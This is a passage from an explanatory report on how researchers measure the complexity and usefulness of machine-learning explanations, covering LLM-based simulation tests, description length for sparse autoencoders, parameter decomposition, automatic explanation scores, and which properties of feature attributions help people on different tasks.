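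These differences matter because longer explanations slowed Lage and colleagues' readers without significantly affecting their accuracy. A simulator that reproduced only human accuracy, even perfectly, would therefore have missed the main drawback of longer explanations. A researcher could use the number of words a language model writes before it answers as a substitute for human response time, but would have to check that this number rises when people take longer.

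People also choose what to read. In a fact-checking study from Sun's thesis, participants saw an AI system's verdict on each claim, usually with an explanation, and could open two passages of evidence. Nearly two-thirds opened both passages for every claim, and some used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. A language model in a simulation test receives a fixed set of information, so the test does not show which parts a person would skip.

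The tools a language model has can change the result. A model that must answer in one word can't write out the automaton's 10,000 updates, so it would do better with table A. If it can write and run a short program, the automaton is easy. Neither result shows how hard the automaton is for a person working with pencil and paper.

A language model's score therefore measures how complex an explanation is for that model, with that prompt and those tools. This is the right measure when a language model will use the explanation. To treat the score as a measure of human difficulty, researchers need evidence that the two change together.

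### What validation would be enough

A convincing test would ask people and the simulator the same questions, with and without the same explanations, and compare how much the explanations improve each one's scores. Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because people and the simulator can both recognise a positive film review and could score similarly even if neither used the explanation. The test would first have to pass the check with the class-naming baseline, since people and language models might otherwise agree only because both had exploited the same leak.

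The test should also vary the complexity of an explanation while holding its faithfulness constant. Some human results are already available, such as those for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' two-feature and eight-feature formulas and for the alien decision sets. The explanations that were harder for people should also be harder for a simulator meant to measure complexity for people. This would be easy to check, but researchers would need new examples because a language model may have been trained on the published studies.

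Agreement on a ranking means little when there are few methods to rank. Two random rankings of three methods have a one in six chance of matching exactly, compared with one in 720 for six methods. The differences between methods must also be large enough for human studies to detect. Narrowing Hase and Bansal's margins of error to one point would take about 175,000 responses, so human studies are unlikely to confirm the replication's gains of one to three points. Only larger differences could realistically be confirmed, which fits Chen and colleagues' advice to pay attention only to significant gaps between agents.

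If a simulator passed these tests, researchers could use it for similar tasks, explanations and readers. They would need to repeat the tests for a different kind of explanation or a different language model. In the replication, concept explanations slightly raised the scores of three simulators but lowered Llama's.

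## How the choice of measure changes the ranking of explanation methods

Sparse autoencoders did well in both ConSim studies, but which autoencoder is best depends on how researchers measure complexity. A sparse autoencoder is a network with a large dictionary of features, each a fixed pattern of activity inside a model. For any given input, it approximates the model's internal activity as a weighted sum of a few of these features. Researchers hope that each feature will match something recognisable, such as legal language or the letter P.

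### Why counting active features favours large dictionaries

People cannot rate features at every step of training, so researchers usually try to minimise the number of features active on each input, which is a form of parsimony.

The count tends to fall as the dictionary grows, because a larger dictionary can hold more specialised features. If the data are images of handwritten digits, an autoencoder with a small dictionary of pen strokes needs several features to draw a 7. With a larger dictionary that contains whole 7s in many styles, it needs only one. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one feature for every image, so the count is always 1. Such an autoencoder has memorised the images, like table A, and does not show what they have in common.

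Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to minimise description length instead. They imagine sending the model's activity to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each input, says which features are active and how strongly. The second part takes at most about

DL = L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits per input, where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. A larger dictionary costs more because it takes more bits to pick out one feature, 10 bits from 1,024 features and 20 from 1,048,576.

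The table shows the results of this formula for one layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 7 bits for each strength. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Description of the activity | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activity | 768 | None | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| Published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible input | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

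The last row, the extreme description, assumes inputs of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits for it because they multiply 7 by 1,999, although their formula adds the two. The autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure. With the correct one, however, it is only 30% shorter than the extreme description, not 90%, and the extreme description is shorter than the raw activity, not longer. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because its description captures only 93% of the variance in the activity, while the other two are exact.

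The result also depends on giving the dictionary an entry for every possible input. If the dictionary instead stores the activity for a billion recorded tokens, picking out an entry takes only about 30 bits, and the formula gives 37 bits per token, far fewer than the autoencoder's 1,405.

The formula leaves out the size of the dictionary, which is what penalises memorising. Each stored pattern takes 5,376 bits, so a dictionary with one pattern per token adds 5,376 bits per token. The published autoencoder's dictionary takes about 134 million bits, or only 0.13 bits per token when shared among a billion tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary in their definition of description length, but leave it out of these calculations because its size does not normally grow with the data, although it does in the extreme case where every token has its own pattern.

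The formula also penalizes very large dictionaries only slightly, because it uses the logarithm of their size. Halving the number of active features from 65 would shorten the description even if the dictionary had to grow from 25,000 features to nearly 80 billion. Anyone who uses description length to choose a dictionary size should therefore include the dictionary itself in that length.

### Strokes, digits and split features

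To test the idea, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and compared only those with the same reconstruction error. They rounded each autoencoder's strengths as coarsely as that error allowed, to about 5 bits, and calculated the average number of bits an efficient code would need per feature.

The choice of measure changed which autoencoder ranked best. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes and could appear in several digits. Autoencoders with more active features and smaller dictionaries had features that looked like fragments or dots, while those with fewer active features and larger dictionaries had features close to whole digits. Counting active features would have favoured this last group.

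The strokes look like a more useful set of parts, but the researchers judged this by looking at the features and did not test whether the strokes helped anyone predict what a model would do. The example is also a favourable case, because people already know that digits consist of strokes.

The two measures also differ on when to split a feature. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for French text and another for legal text. It can represent a French contract by activating both, or it can have a third feature for French legal text. With the third feature, the other two mean "French but not legal" and "legal but not French", so at most one of the three is active at a time. The table shows the results if 10% of texts are French and 10% are legal.

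| | 1% of texts are both | 8% of texts are both |
|---|---|---|
| Average active features, two in the dictionary | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average active features, three in the dictionary | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits, two in the dictionary | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bits, three in the dictionary | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Counting active features always favours the third feature, but description length favours it only when the combination is common enough that giving it its own code shortens the total description. The difference matters in practice because large dictionaries can contain many variants of one feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite an autoencoder that learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

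Description length can also favour more active features. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. A conventional autoencoder might have separate features for "bird" and "animal other than a bird", with 0.20 active on average and a description length of 0.90 bits. One could instead send "animal" first and say whether it is a bird only when "animal" is active. The average number of active features rises to 0.25, but the description length falls slightly, to 0.88 bits.

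### Dividing up the parameters

Sharkey is also an author of a method that applies description length to a network's parameters instead of its activity. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, call it attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits the parameters into components, and training pushes these towards three goals:

- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the original parameters.
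- **Minimality.** A few components are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- **Simplicity.** Each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

To train for minimality, a program uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input, because testing every combination of components would take too long. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. The program then runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them to reduce any difference from the original output.

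A component is simpler when its matrices have low rank, because it can be described with fewer numbers. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns normally takes 589,824 numbers to write down, but a rank-1 matrix of that size takes only 1,536, in two lists of 768.

A neuron-by-neuron account of the network is perfectly accurate, like the ResNet printout, but Braun and colleagues reject it because it is unnecessarily long and single neurons often serve several unrelated functions. Their method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks. The first stored more features than it had dimensions, the second computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers. They say the method is still difficult to apply to larger networks, and they plan to reduce the computation it needs and its sensitivity to the training settings.

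One objection is that a description of what happens on each input can be short while the full description is long, and people may not understand either. Suppose a language model had a million components, each storing one fact, and used ten of them on a given input. Naming those ten would take only about 200 bits. But even if each component were a single rank-1 matrix, like the one above, the full list of components would contain about 1.5 billion numbers.

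Each component would also be a set of numbers until someone found out that it stored, for example, the fact that the sky is blue. Finding this out was easy in the toy networks because the researchers already knew the mechanisms. Dividing a network into parts that people can study separately is useful even if the parts have no labels, but description length does not measure how hard the parts are to label.

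### How researchers score explanations in practice

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed the automatic scores that researchers use to evaluate explanations in *Unifying VXAI*. They found 362 publications that proposed a score or a variant of one, combined similar scores into 41 groups, and classified each group in three ways.

Tests of explanations can be sorted in three ways. The first is by which of seven qualities they measure: parsimony, plausibility (agreement with human expectations), coverage (having an explanation for every case), fidelity (what this report calls faithfulness), continuity (giving similar explanations for similar inputs), consistency (giving the same explanation each time) and efficiency. The second is by the type of explanation, such as feature attributions, examples or natural language. The third is by how much they require besides the explanation and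 the input. Tests at the lowest of five levels require nothing else. Higher levels involve observing the model, changing its inputs or changing the model itself, and the highest requires a special set-up, such as data for which the right explanation is known.

Fidelity has the most groups, with 18 that measure it directly. Parsimony has only five, but versions of one of them, the size of the explanation, appear in 51 publications. Size belongs to the lowest level because a program can calculate it without running the model, which takes much less computation than most tests of fidelity.

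Dembinsky and colleagues call parsimony a proxy for interpretability because only tests with people can show whether people understand an explanation. Like Bhatt and colleagues, they use parsimony because people can take in only a limited amount of information. They add that automatic scores cannot replace human judgements of whether an explanation is accessible or helpful. Their review covers only automatic scores, so its 41 groups do not include simulation tests with people.

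Plausibility, the other quality they associate with interpretability, carries the risk that Herman describes. The group with the most publications, 119, compares explanations with a supposedly correct answer. The answer often comes from human annotators, who mark the parts of an input they consider important. If a model relies on something strange, an accurate explanation of the model will score badly. Dembinsky and colleagues also note that a method for explaining images can do well on such tests by always highlighting the centre.

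Few of these scores have an agreed threshold for a good explanation, and researchers disagree on how to combine them. Suppose one method uses 3 features and reproduces 80% of a model's outputs, while another uses 12 features and reproduces 92%. Subtracting one point per feature from these percentages gives 77 and 80, so the longer explanation ranks higher. Subtracting two points per feature gives 74 and 68, so the shorter one ranks higher. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend reporting several complementary measures and comparing each with a simple or random baseline. When in doubt, they consider fidelity the most important measure.

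### Concise but hard to read

Scoring length and readability separately can reveal explanations that do well on one and badly on the other. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, asked four models to classify images from a few labelled examples and explain each answer. The models had to write their explanations in ordinary prose, as a list of visual features, as if-then rules, or in description logic, a formal notation for definitions (for example, "Tulip ≡ hasVisualFeature(cupShape) ⊓ hasVisualFeature(sixPetals)").

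Another language model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Its instructions defined conciseness as containing nothing redundant and comprehensibility as being simple and readable for ordinary users.

| Form of explanation | Conciseness | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 4.81 | 4.95 |
| List of features | 4.97 | 4.99 |
| If-then rules | 4.95 | 4.92 |
| Description logic | 4.94 | 3.97 |

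Prose ranks last for conciseness but second for comprehensibility. Description logic scores nearly as high as the best for conciseness but about a point below the others for comprehensibility. Every conciseness score is close to the maximum, so the differences between them are tiny. The table is therefore better evidence that conciseness fails to detect unreadable explanations than that it ranks explanations usefully.

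A concise explanation can contain very little. One of the models, Qwen3 VL 8B, wrote explanations in description logic that scored a perfect 5.00 for conciseness but only 1.06 for mentioning the important things in the image. It also classified images less accurately when it had to use this notation (83.0%) than when it gave no explanation (95.1%).

These scores are ratings, and nobody had to use the explanations to predict anything. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues checked the scoring model against researchers' ratings of 192 explanations and found correlations of 0.73 for comprehensibility and 0.50 for conciseness. Researchers who can already read the notation may underestimate how difficult it is for ordinary users. The low score for description logic is unsurprising, because the instructions for that form ruled out natural language in part of the explanation.

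### The useful property depends on the task

Even studies of the same task can rank methods differently. In counterfactual simulation, the automated agents that Chen and colleagues trained did best with LIME, while Hase and Bansal's participants did best with prototypes. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out this disagreement in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that comparing whole methods does not show why one works better, so they varied the properties of feature attributions instead.

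They used three properties of attributions. A faithful attribution reproduces the system's behaviour on inputs close to the given one, a sparse one has few non-zero weights, and a robust one changes little between similar inputs. They made four kinds of attribution, each as faithful as its other requirements allowed. The first had to be sparse, the second robust, and the third both, while neither requirement applied to the fourth.

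The study first used simulated users, small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples, to predict which attributions would help people most. It then tested these predictions on human participants, who used advice from an "alien researcher" to answer questions about imaginary aliens. They had to decide whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait, whether a changed measurement would raise or lower a patient's risk score, or whether an alien was healthy. Some of those judging health were under time pressure.

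| Task | Predicted best | Significant results, all participants | Significant results, better half of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a forbidden trait | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | Faithful beat the other three |
| Predict the effect of a change | Robust | Robust beat sparse | Robust beat the other three |
| Predict the output | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse-and-robust | Faithful beat both robust kinds |
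| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparse | None | Sparse beat faithful |

Sparse attributions were poor for detecting the forbidden trait because its influence was often small, and shortening an attribution removes the smallest weights first. The same brevity may have helped under time pressure because it left fewer numbers to multiply and add.

Robust attributions helped people predict how changes to the input would affect the system's score because the score followed a general trend with small ups and downs around it. Suppose a patient's risk generally rises with pulse rate but dips slightly between 70 and 71 beats a minute. An attribution that is faithful at 70 shows that a faster pulse lowers the risk. A reader who relied on it would wrongly predict that an increase to 80 lowers the risk, while a reader who knew only the general trend would predict correctly.

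The evidence from human participants is weaker than the evidence from simulated users. The simulations predicted 17 differences between kinds of attribution, of which 7 were significant among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half. Only 156 of the 287 people recruited passed the comprehension checks. The median group size was 10, so the better-performing half of a group was about five people. The detection of forbidden traits is the most secure result because it held among all participants. Nofshin and colleagues chose artificial systems in which the properties conflict, so the differences may be smaller in ordinary systems.

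### What goes wrong when people optimise each measure

When researchers optimise explanations for a measure, the explanation that scores best may be poor in ways the measure doesn't capture. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a measure used to generate explanations may no longer be a reliable test of them. For example, many methods produce counterfactual explanations by searching for the smallest change to an input that reverses the model's output, so measuring the size of the changes afterwards mostly confirms that the search worked.

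If sparsity is the only goal, the best attribution gives every feature a weight of zero. Nofshin and colleagues point out that this is perfectly sparse but contains no information. Requiring faithfulness excludes it, but the shortest faithful explanation can still be unreadable. Any regularity in a code can be used to shorten it, so the shortest possible code has almost no regularity and looks random. A program with the right decoder can use such a code, but a person who sees only the code can't.

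Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this by adding a requirement called independent additivity. People must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations. Without this requirement, a reader might have to learn how every feature affects every other, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs. Most sparse autoencoders meet the requirement, at least mathematically, because they add up their active features. Much of their readability therefore comes from a restriction on the form of the code, which description length alone would not impose.

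Optimising for human simulation can instead produce explanations that help people predict a system without describing how it works. Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone from 40 postcodes, and 95% of its decisions happen to match a rule about income. The explanation "it rejects people with low incomes" lets readers predict 95% of the decisions. Readers given the true list of postcodes predict only 90% if they misread it one time in ten. A simulation test on typical applicants would then rank the false income explanation above the list of postcodes.

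Researchers can catch this error by testing high-income applicants from the rejected postcodes, but only if they already suspect that postcode matters. Leaked class names in automated tests are a similar problem, because they raise the score without providing any information about the mechanism.

### Three uses of an explanation

How much these failures matter depends on who will use the explanation. In automated verification, a program reads the explanation and checks a claim about the system, as with compact proofs. The relevant measures are the explanation's length in the program's language and the computation needed to check it. A dense code or a million unlabelled components is acceptable if the program can process it within limits on both. Scores from human simulation tests are irrelevant. Faithfulness matters even more than usual, because no person will notice if an explanation is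 absurd.

An expert debugging a system needs to know what to change. If engineers believed the explanation about income, they could spend weeks correcting how the bank's model handles income and leave its use of postcodes unchanged. They need an explanation that matches the system's inner workings, even if a simpler one predicts its outputs equally well. They also need to be able to examine the explanation's parts separately. An engineer who removes one of dozens of features for the letter P may find that the others still produce the fault. Length is less of a problem because experts have more time and know the technical vocabulary. A good test would measure whether they find the fault, as in the debugging task Chen and colleagues simulated.

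Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what would have led to a different decision. Nofshin and colleagues compare this applicant with an employee who checks whether the bank's system used illegal information such as gender. The applicant may prefer to see only the few most influential factors, while the employee may need every detail, because even a small influence could break the rules. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to be best for both.

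The shortest explanation may not suit the applicant either. "You are too young" is brief and may be true, but the applicant can't act on it. Actionability, one of the groups in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, concerns this problem.

In the running example, someone who wants to know which single change to the ten input bits would have changed the output can look up ten rows in table A. With automaton B, they have to run rule 45 ten times, which takes 100,000 updates, or nearly 28 hours at one a second. For an applicant, counterfactual simulation is therefore a much better guide to complexity than length in bits. But an applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful or merely persuasive, so someone with access to the system has to check that first.
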